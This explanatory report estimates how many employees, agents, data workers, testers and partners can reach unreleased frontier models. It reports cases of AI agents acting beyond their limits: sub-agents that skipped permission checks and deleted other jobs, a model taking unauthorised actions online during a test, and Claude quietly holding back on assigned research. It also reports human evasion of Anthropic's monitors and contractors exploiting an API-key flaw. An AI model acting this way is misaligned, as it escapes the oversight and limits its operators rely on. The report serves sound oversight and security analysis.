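None of these four companies appears to have publicly described its internal rollout in as much detail as Anthropic has. The best evidence for Google is indirect. Delaney and Acharya estimated that the models behind Gemini were in use for months before release, and at least the people who trained and evaluated them must have had access during that time. We can only guess whether the engineers who put Gemini into Google's other products also had access, and they could easily outnumber DeepMind's researchers.

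The xAI leak of July 2025 suggests that one person's access to the company's systems could cover dozens of internal models at once. Under strict need-to-know rules, a leak like that would have exposed one or two. This is a single case, though, and xAI may have given its own employees narrower permissions or changed its system since.

The number of internal users is even harder to estimate at Meta and Microsoft. Both have large software workforces that could try a model in everyday products before customers see it. If they do, their internal users could outnumber Anthropic's entire staff, but the companies' size doesn't show that either grants such access. Microsoft's employees may also work with models that other developers train, in which case this report would count them as partner staff.

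### Who gets versions that refuse less

Employees with access to a model don't all have the same version. During training, Anthropic keeps a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview that "does not include any safeguards", and its evaluators use that version in weapons tests.

Other teams use such versions too. The researchers who build Anthropic's internal monitoring needed examples of a model thinking about sabotage, so they prompted a helpful-only model to play a misaligned one and checked whether the monitor detected this. Anthropic also mentions a "limited-refusal" version of Mythos Preview. In its February 2026 report, the company assessed the alignment of a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals separately from that of the standard model.

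One incident from the August report shows why safety researchers might want a version that refuses less. As part of a controlled experiment, a team asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but held back on inventing new ones, and the team only discovered this three days later, when someone read the research notebook. Finding out that late wastes researchers' time and leaves them unsure which earlier results to trust.

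No developer appears to publish how many employees can use model versions with fewer refusals. The known uses suggest that the users are evaluators, monitoring researchers and some safety teams, who would be a minority of technical staff. But Anthropic's limited-refusal version could have many more users if the company offered it for general coding, which the available descriptions don't rule out.

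Permissions meant for staff can also reach outsiders by mistake. The Next Web reported that a flag intended only for internal use had switched off the bioweapons filters for roughly 50,000 outside data workers.

### Who can reach the weights

Permission to use a model is separate from permission to access its weights. Anthropic protects the weights by requiring a second employee's approval, and it also has other safeguards. Employees can run only approved software on company devices, and they log in with physical security keys designed to defeat fake login pages. People with privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. The network rejects operations from unapproved locations, even if someone has stolen valid credentials. Other rules prevent anyone from writing the weights to storage outside the company's perimeter.

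The controls limit how people reach the weights, but they don't show how many people can. Anthropic's definition of a "sophisticated insider" is a useful starting point for a count because it includes both people with standing access and people who can request temporary access. A count for a given day would include people with standing access and anyone with a current temporary approval. Adding everyone eligible to request access could make the count many times larger.

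Researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, recommended in a 2024 report on securing model weights that developers authorise fewer people to access the weights and keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. Anthropic's published measures address the second recommendation more directly than the first. They make each person's access shorter and easier to detect, but the company has not announced a limit on how many people have access.

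Anthropic says it designed its security to stop criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that can exploit unknown software flaws. According to rud.is, Anthropic believes no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard needed to stop them. Six of the ten controls in the August report carry caveats that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't tell how much to rely on each one.

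Anthropic expects its security risk to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in quality. New data centres also need staff, which probably increases the number of people who work close to the weights. As Anthropic makes it harder for rivals to copy a model by collecting its answers through the public service, rivals have more reason to try to steal the weights instead, including by approaching an employee.

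### Monitoring covers most staff, not all

Companies can also limit internal use by monitoring it. Anthropic runs automated monitors on its employees' sessions to detect agents deceiving users, sabotaging tasks, weakening security or interfering with the monitors. In April 2026 the monitors covered every response that involved extended reasoning in the most common agent tools, but less than 1% of some other traffic. A second automated stage filters out false alarms, and researchers review about 50 sessions a week by hand, or about one for every 86 employees as of July.

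Anthropic says the monitors cover "most internal users". An incident in the August report shows why the exceptions matter. An employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks and ran outside monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster, which is how staff noticed the problem. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very probably have prevented the sub-agents from skipping the checks, but monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all work on such clusters.

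Counting a developer's internal users from its logs, the obvious method, would have missed this employee. Counting everyone with permission would have included the employee, but also people who had never opened the model. The two methods give a lower and an upper figure, and a developer that published both would settle much of the uncertainty in this section.

In an outside test, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to evade the monitors. Anthropic reported that a newer version of the monitor caught most of the attack strategies, up from half for the first version, but that the best human strategy got past both almost every time. Anthropic is reassured that its models don't seem to know about the system's weaknesses. That argument doesn't apply to employees, some of whom helped to build the system or can read the details. Anthropic made the unredacted April report available to its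 technical employees in general.

Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI tools to search them for concerning behaviour by human insiders and models. It calls this state "eyes on everything" and has tied the plan to a future threshold, when AI substantially speeds up AI research.

### Agents as internal users

Much of the internal use of new models is now work done by agents, rather than a person typing a question and reading the answer. By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every employee hour across Anthropic, and about 19 for every employee hour in research. A researcher's eight-hour day therefore came with about 152 hours of agent work, equivalent to more than six agents running around the clock.

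These ratios allow a rough estimate of how many agents run at once. Anthropic had about 4,700 employees in mid-August. If they worked 40 hours a week, the six-to-one ratio implies about 1.1 million agent hours a week. That is about 6,700 agents at a time if they ran evenly around the clock, or about 28,000 if they ran only while their users were at work. The reported figure of about 30,000 agents at a time on one platform is close to the top of this range. It may include agents that run in the background without an employee directing them, which the six-to-one ratio leaves out.

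Anthropic's share-sale filing values the company's own use of Claude at the prices it charges customers, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September. In April 2026 it exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares, for the first time.

Headcount slightly less than doubled over the same eight months, so the value of use per employee rose about 130-fold. Not all of the increase came from additional work, because switching to a more expensive model raises the value even if employees give it the same tasks. The figure also covers every Claude model, including those already on sale. Still, a rise this large means that the amount of internal use is now almost useless for estimating how many people are responsible for it, since a company could double its use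 in a month without giving more employees access.

Agents have also made it harder for employees to oversee what the models do. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase. The average daily volume of code per engineer over the previous three months was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In April, Anthropic still described human review of code before it entered the shared codebase. Its engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing work than writing it, but their reviewing time cannot have grown 45-fold, so they cannot read all the code as carefully as they did in 2024.

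Counting each engineer once, however many agents they start, works less well for automated processes. In February, Anthropic described using Opus 4.6 in settings "both with and without human operators", and a process that generates training data overnight may have no obvious user. The best people to count as its users are the employees who can change its instructions or read its output, and they may not be the people who set it up.

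An agent can also have more access than its user intended. Anthropic does not let Mythos Preview manage access controls, so the model can't grant itself or its user new permissions through the normal route. The company occasionally gives the model fairly sensitive internal access, and says this raises the risk of exposing data. In its risk assessment for the model, Anthropic also considers whether agents could set up a lasting deployment inside the company without authorisation, which would be internal use with no human user.

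Account records can undercount the people using an unreleased model when colleagues share an agent. If a team sets up an agent that runs on the model and lets colleagues send it requests through a chat channel, everyone in the channel can use the model, though they may not know which model is answering. Even if 50 people had been giving the agent work, a count of accounts would show only the person who set it up.

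## How many data workers use developers' models, and who vets them?

Data workers who work through outside vendors may be the largest group of people with access to frontier models before release, and they don't appear on developers' staff lists. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 such workers used the platforms on which Anthropic collects human feedback. Anthropic had about 1,960 employees near the middle of that period.

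### How human feedback trains a model

Developers usually get human feedback through vendors, which recruit workers, pay them and assign them to projects. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation as one of Anthropic's sources of training data.

In the simplest task, a worker reads a question and two answers from the model and picks the better answer. If the developer generated both answers in advance, the worker never sends the model a message. In an open-ended task, the worker also writes the question and can continue the conversation for as long as the task allows.

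The developer uses these choices to build a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. A common method assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers, A and B, have equal scores, the predicted chance that a worker prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the workers' choices as closely as possible, then trains the main model to give answers that score highly.

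The scores are least reliable for kinds of answers that the workers never saw. As training changes the model, it starts to produce such answers, and some score well without being good. The developer therefore needs people to judge newer checkpoints, so data workers can be using a model well before the public can.

### Eleven months without classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with safety classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Its plan for protecting those models also included offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response to new jailbreaks. But until April 2026, the classifiers did not block anything on the human-feedback platforms.

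The cause was a setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and the logging of classifier alerts. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, reported that a message that should have raised an alarm never reached a reviewer, and Anthropic could find it later only by going back to the raw transcripts.

The workers produced around 133 million exchanges with the models in those eleven months. Anthropic found the problem after publishing its first Risk Report in February 2026, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in that report.

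### Were the models unreleased?

Some data workers have almost certainly used unreleased models, since much human feedback is meant to improve a model that is still in training. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview mentions such workers, and an incident in April 2026, described below, shows that people could reach that model through the vendors' systems.

Clubic goes further and says that workers used the platforms to evaluate Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic announced both models in June 2026, two months after the gap closed, so the claim could only be true of early checkpoints, and not for the whole eleven months.

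The workers may also have used models that were already on sale, for example to collect data on how people talk to them. Neither The Next Web nor rud.is breaks down the 133 million exchanges by model. The figure of 50,000 is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how many people used unreleased models through these platforms in that period.

### Is 50,000 a cumulative count?

The figure appears to be cumulative, because it accompanies the total number of exchanges over the eleven months. Probably far fewer people worked on a typical day.

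Each person had about 2,660 exchanges on average. If an exchange took three minutes, including reading the instructions and the answers, that is roughly 133 hours of work per person, or a little over three weeks full-time. The table shows how the estimate changes with the assumed time per exchange.

| Average time per exchange | Hours per person | Workers needed at 40 hours a week | Workers needed at 10 hours a week |
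|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 44 | about 1,200 | about 4,600 |
| 3 minutes | 133 | about 3,500 | about 14,000 |
| 5 minutes | 222 | about 5,800 | about 23,000 |

On these assumptions, fewer than half of the 50,000 were working in a typical week, and possibly far fewer. Either most people stayed briefly or most worked a few hours at a time. The number with a working login on a given day could have been higher than any figure in the table if the vendors were slow to close the accounts of people who had stopped.

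The count of outside workers could be slightly too high for two reasons. Anthropic's own teams used the same infrastructure, so the total may include some of their members. A person who worked for two vendors could also be counted twice if Anthropic counted accounts, as companies often do.

### What most of the workers could do

The vast majority could ask a model about any subject and follow up on its answers, with no classifier to block their requests or its replies.

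Without classifiers, a standard version of Claude would still have refused many harmful requests. Some red-teaming projects may have used versions that refuse less, but no public count exists of the workers on those projects.

In the same period, Anthropic limited the hackers in its bug bounty to eight preset biological questions, while a data worker with an open-ended task could ask the model anything, and its filters were already off.

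### Who checked the workers

Anthropic left the vetting to its vendors. It wrote that many of them "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the less demanding of Anthropic's two categories of chemical and biological weapons risk. It concerns known weapons, and the other concerns new ones.

Anthropic added in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, most easily as a red-teamer. Red-teamers are paid to ask dangerous questions, so a malicious one would have had an excuse for asking them. The April date suggests that screening or access changed that month, but the date may refer only to the return of the classifiers.

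The data workers were exempted from the classifiers by accident, whereas customers had to pass a manual review to get an exemption. Vendors usually have commercial reasons to check that a worker writes well, knows a subject and isn't cheating. Those checks wouldn't catch a competent biologist who wanted to do harm, and a project that needed biologists might well prefer such an applicant.

### What Anthropic found when it looked back

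After finding the gap, Anthropic used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search every message people sent in the affected period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming exercises.

Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

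The review is good evidence that ordinary workers were not asking for help with weapons on any scale. It is weaker evidence about the person Anthropic worried about in its footnote, who would have taken a red-teaming job and whose requests would be among the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If the 30 transcripts that staff read came from this group, they read about 8% of it. If five of the 378 were malicious, a random sample of 30 would miss all five about two times in three.

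A search that judges one transcript at a time also has trouble detecting a project spread over many conversations. Anthropic gives this as a reason for keeping customers' data for 30 days. According to rud.is, the company argues that no single request in weapons development looks harmful on its own, and that the pattern appears only across many requests.

Anthropic also makes an argument that does not depend on the review. It believes that a model gives meaningful help with a biological weapon only through sustained use over weeks, and most of the workers' conversations were short. The blogger thezvi doubts this, arguing that someone trying to build a weapon may be stuck on only one or two problems, and that a single conversation could solve one of them.

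Which side is right depends on what a would-be attacker lacks. A novice needs help with almost every step, so a few short conversations would not get them far. A trained scientist missing one piece of knowledge might need only one good answer. Anthropic's argument is much stronger for the novice, but vendors looking for subject experts are more likely to hire the scientist. Short conversations can also add up, since the average worker spent between 44 and 222 hours on the platforms if the assumptions in the table are right.

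### What Anthropic changed

The classifiers have covered the feedback platforms since April 2026. Anthropic also revised its February report, changing its rating of the risk from its models from very low to low. Its current rating for chemical and biological weapons is low but not negligible.

Anthropic now thinks it more likely that similar problems exist that it has not found, and this worried it more than the 133 million exchanges did. thezvi agrees that this is the right concern, and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and apply on a very large scale. The setting had a plausible purpose, and for eleven months nobody noticed that it also applied to tens of thousands of outsiders.

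Anthropic said it published the failure partly so that other developers would check for the same gap. As of August 2026, The Next Web knew of no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The gap may be unique to Anthropic, or other developers may have had it without finding or disclosing it.

### Contractors who reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic about a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests directly to a model. They used it to run models unrelated to their assigned work.

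The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not reach model weights, customer data or the company's core networks. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low.

Anthropic took 90 minutes to respond once it had the tip, but it learned of the problem only after several weeks, and from an outsider.

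An API key also gives a worker more access than a chat page, where they type one message at a time. With a key, they can use a program that sends requests all day and connects the model to other tools, which moves them from the "converse" tier of access to "run as an agent".

thezvi thinks weapons work was an unlikely use of the key and worries more about distillation, the practice of collecting a model's answers to train a copy of it. Anthropic counts an attempt as a successful distillation attack only if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and clearly improves the copy at high-risk tasks. A program that gathered one transcript a minute would pass 10,000 in a week. There is no sign that these contractors did so, but the two weeks would have been long enough.

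### Other developers and their vendors

For other developers, the available numbers come mostly from press reports and vendors' own publicity, and they measure different things.

xAI employs many of its raters directly and calls them tutors. Press reports in September 2025 put its annotation team at about 1,500 people and described the company dismissing about 500 of them, while it planned to hire many more specialists. The 1,500 is a simultaneous count of active workers, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 50,000, and the dismissal of a third of the team put it out of date at once.

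Google hires raters for Gemini through contractors such as GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi. In September 2025, press reports put GlobalLogic's team of more skilled raters at nearly 2,000, most of them in the US, up from 25 in 2023. That figure counts only active workers and excludes GlobalLogic's less specialised raters and everyone at other firms. Some of the team judged answers from products already in public use, so not all of them had access to an unreleased model.

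Vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Turing recruit data workers for several developers. They often advertise the number of people who have signed up, which can be hundreds of times the number working. Turing has advertised a pool of about four million people, most of whom have probably never worked on a frontier model.

Mercor's figure is closer to a count of workers. The company said in October 2025 that it managed more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day. At an average of $85 an hour, that would pay for about 17,600 hours a day, or 2,200 people working eight hours each. Here too, the contractors outnumber the full-time equivalent by more than ten to one, and some of the work is for customers that are not frontier developers.

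Scale AI has drawn much of its workforce from outside the US. According to press reports in August 2023, at least 10,000 people in the Philippines were on its Remotasks platform. A developer that uses such a vendor may know less about where the vendor's workers are, and who is actually doing the work, than about its own staff.

### Workers who serve several developers

Adding up the workforces of different developers would count some people more than once, because the same vendors serve rival companies. Surge AI has worked for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Scale AI also worked for several of them, until Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025 and, according to press reports, Google and OpenAI moved their work elsewhere.

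The same person could plausibly rate Claude's answers one month and Gemini's the next. The work is often part-time and projects end without much notice, so workers have good reason to register with more than one vendor and take whatever is available. But developers that use the same vendor don't necessarily share workers, since a vendor can keep its projects apart.

Vendors usually protect against leaks by requiring workers to sign confidentiality agreements, and they often give each project a code name to hide the customer. These agreements deter workers less than they deter employees. An employee who leaks risks a career and possibly valuable shares, whereas a worker who has spent 44 hours on a platform risks a part-time job and may be in a country where a lawsuit isn't worth the developer's trouble.

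### How much can a worker learn from isolated answers?

There is a reasonable case for leaving most data workers out of a count of people with access, because many see isolated answers under a code name and could not say which model wrote them.

This description is wrong about most of the people on Anthropic's platforms, because the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations. It fits workers who rate a fixed set of answers, since they can't ask the model for anything and one answer reveals little about what the model can do. If all 50,000 had been doing that kind of work, the missing classifiers would hardly have mattered.

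Hiding a model's name from workers protects the developer's secrets more than it protects the public. A worker who can't tell a new checkpoint from last year's model has little to leak to a rival or a journalist. But someone who wants help with a weapon, or who is collecting answers to train a copy, can use correct answers without knowing which model gave them.

Code names also hide a model's identity only while people stay on the page they were given. API requests normally have to specify a model, so the contractors who reached Mythos Preview probably knew which model they were using.

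## How many outside testers and partner staff get early access?

Developers choose their outside testers and partners by name, so these groups are easier to list than data workers. Testers probe an unreleased model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Partner staff work for customers, cloud providers and other organisations that get a model early. Several hundred people may test a major model before launch, most of them briefly. Partner staff probably number in the thousands, since Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and announced about 150 more in June. Developers seldom publish how many people inside those organisations can log in.

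### Who the testers are

OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. It named the US and UK government AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs in its answers to a questionnaire for AI companies, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers, and Pattern Labs, now Irregular, is a security company. In one survey answer, a company acknowledged outside evaluators but declined to name them, so published lists are probably incomplete.

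The government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They work under voluntary agreements, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company as one of the first to sign with both.

Developers also recruit experts individually. According to its system cards, OpenAI worked with more than 50 experts for GPT-4 in 2023, more than 100 red-teamers for GPT-4o in 2024, and more than 400 outside testers and experts for GPT-5 in 2025. These counts may not cover the same kinds of work, but the group clearly grew over those roughly two and a half years.

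GPT-5 had more than 400 testers in total, who put in more than 9,000 hours, or about 22 hours each. If the work had lasted eight weeks, 28 full-time people could have done it, so the number testing on a typical day was probably far below 400.

Hackers in bug bounties, such as the hundred or more a month in Anthropic's, are a separate group.

### How long testers have a model

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected what developers and testers have published about how long outside access lasted. The table lists the entries for 2025 and 2026.

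| Model | Outside tester | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's own account |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Microsoft's red team, more than 70 experts | "Several weeks" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
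| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | A one-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | 8 days |

Claude Opus 4.6 did the original research for this list and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The list also leaves out tests with no published length. Later models had outside testers too. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

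Only Microsoft's team, with 70 experts, has a published head-count, and it is the least independent tester in the table. As miclchen notes, Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its experts would fit at least as well under partner staff.

Six organisations did all the testing in the table, and METR tested five of the releases, so adding up the testers for each model would overstate the number of organisations. A few evaluators therefore see unreleased models from several rival companies. Starting in February 2026, for example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That access included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which the public often cannot see in full.

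Most of these periods are short by the European Union's standard. Its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release, which is close to that, but its evaluation took three weeks. Apollo Research got a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before launch. It decided that developing the experiments it needed would take too long and gave no formal assessment.

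Individual red-teamers can have access to a model for much longer than institutional evaluators do. GPT-4o's red-teamers had access to successive snapshots from early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch, and OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 seven months before its release. Evaluators may get access so late because their findings are more meaningful when the model is close to its final version, whereas red-teamers can help developers while it is still changing.

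A UK AISI tester who worked eight-hour days on Claude Opus 4.6 would have had 24 hours with it. On the assumptions used for Anthropic's data workers, the average worker spent 44 to 222 hours on Anthropic's platforms. The tester can do much more in an hour, by running automated tests in parallel and with safeguards reduced, so days of access are a poor measure of how much an outsider can do with a model.

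### Testing with safeguards off

According to OpenAI (2026), some outside cyber evaluations use "custom configurations, including lowered safeguards". Anthropic also reduces the cyber safeguards for its cyber evaluators and for "a subset of early access partners". Neither company has published how many people get this access, and miclchen's list doesn't record which safeguards were off in each test.

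Several outside tests went wrong in the summer of 2026. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models running without cyber safeguards had reached real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a UK AISI test in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. OpenAI reported that model activity had gone beyond the intended limits at two of its testing partners.

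Anthropic then paused all outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models, so for a time the number of people doing that work should have fallen to zero. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic published the rules on 31 August:

- The test runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet access by default. Its only outside connection goes to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox.
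- Before the evaluation begins, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape from it. People supervise this closely, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- The tester checks that someone could actually solve the task. An agent facing an impossible task often looks for other routes, which may lead outside the test.
- The prompt sets out the permitted targets and actions. It gives network limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment.
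- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model leaves the permitted scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

The rule about wording comes from the July incidents, in which the prompts wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to question whether the systems it found were real.

The rules are sensible precautions against a misbehaving model, but they place no controls on the testers themselves, such as background checks or a limit on how many staff may hold a key. They also cover only cyber evaluations that partners run with their own tools. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing companion rules for partners who have Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

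Testers' own security also affects who can use unreleased models. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year. The key was for public models, but if it had given access to a pre-release model, the attackers could have used that model from anywhere until someone noticed.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI developer, sees models during training and can talk to the staff who build them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described the intended access as "comparable to an employee's".

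According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access by 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Before the promise, it had run a three-week pilot to which METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control misbehaving AI, each sent one person.

| Developer | Evaluator | Arrangement | People |
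|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | Pilot, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | 2 |
| Anthropic | METR | Employee-like access, under way by 15 October | 6 |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture | Chosen on 18 September, at an early stage in October | Not published |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review of one chapter of the August Risk Report | Not published |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Four months, agreed in November | 6 |
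| OpenAI | METR | Assessment of one large training run | Not published |
| OpenAI | Transluce, an AI evaluator | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027 | Not published |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Analysis of training runs | Not published |

OpenAI would have 24 embedded evaluators if each of its four new teams had six people, as Apollo's does. Adding METR's six at Anthropic, and allowing for Faculty and SecureBio, would bring the total to roughly 30 to 50. Anthropic had one METR evaluator for about every 880 employees.

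That ratio could change. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, or about $400 million a year together. A quarter of that would pay for 200 evaluators, assuming each costs $500,000 a year. But much of the money may go to computing and software, and some of the evaluators might never work inside Anthropic.

The METR team has much more access than an ordinary tester. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. SecureBio is on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where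 evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints and source code. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators can't access the company's Slack messages, can speak only to certain staff, and aren't checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Their dismissal gives them a reason to be critical, but the published terms support them on this point.

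Both companies worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that evaluators in the July pilot worked on devices that "never left the premises" and had someone with them on site. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes further measures under discussion, including a ban on working inside two developers at once. These conditions are stricter than those most employees face, and they apply to a few dozen people. The ban would also make counting easier, since nobody could be in two developers' totals on the same day.

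Some outsiders learn about unreleased models without necessarily using them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on non-public information, most of which Anthropic then redacted from the key evidence. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this information included benchmark scores for unreleased models, and that the work was separate from the embedded programme. Someone who has seen only the scores could leak them but could not misuse the model, so a count of users should leave them out.

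The evaluators' independence is a separate problem from their number. More than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on 18 September asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the developers and take no payment that depends on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, while METR uses its own funding. A paid evaluator may be as careful with a model as an unpaid one, but might have more reason to overlook careless use by others inside the company.

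### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said that many partners had "already been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks". Internal deployment began on 24 February and, according to the company's risk assessment for the model, came before the release to "a small set of external customers".

Outside access therefore began after 24 February and probably before the last week of March. If "several weeks" means at least three, some partners had the model by 17 March. The programme was not yet public, so a count based on published information in late March would have missed everyone in it. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that this early release should have counted as a public deployment under Anthropic's safety policy, which did not define the term.

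Anthropic named eleven launch partners besides itself: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It had also given access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it put the combined group at roughly 50 and said it would extend access to about 150 more (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

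The June group was more varied than the first. Cybersecurity Dive reported that its members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and telecommunications operators. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so between 50 and 200 organisations were actually using the model in early June. Axios reported that the company had "expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments", but that figure probably includes some that were still waiting for access.

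These partners are the clearest example of a restricted release. Anthropic picked them, and in June it set conditions for the new ones. But each organisation presumably decides which of its employees get a login, so Anthropic may not have vetted any of the individual users.

A full list of partners and Anthropic staff would not have included the data-labelling contractors who accessed Mythos Preview through an API key that spring.

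### Trusted-access programmes

Trusted access is a more permanent form of restricted release. The developer sells a filtered model to everyone and gives vetted users a version that refuses less. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that OpenAI vets security researchers and organisations and gives them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for hunting bugs and studying malware. In June 2026 Anthropic was planning its own formal programme for Mythos 5 and later models, but had given no date.

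The number of approvals OpenAI grants is hard to interpret because an approval adds one person if it goes to an individual researcher but might add hundreds if it goes to a company. Axios doesn't report how many of each OpenAI approved. It does report that organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview, which shows that demand exceeded the number of places.

Users in these programmes get an unreleased version of GPT-5.5, a model the public can also use. Similarly, Mythos 5 runs on the same weights as the public Claude Fable 5. Anthropic offered the organisations in the Mythos Preview programme an upgrade to Mythos 5, so adding up the users of the two models would count many people twice.

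### Cloud providers

Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the three largest cloud providers, are Glasswing partners, and their security staff use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their companies' software. When a cloud provider hosts a developer's model, the engineers who maintain the computers it runs on could also have access.

If a developer wants a model to be available through a cloud service on launch day, engineers must do some of the setup beforehand, which includes loading the weights onto the provider's machines, testing that requests get through, and fixing whatever breaks. A few engineers may send the model test messages, while others may never use it but have enough control over the machines to potentially access the weights. Encryption and access controls can reduce the number of people in the second group.

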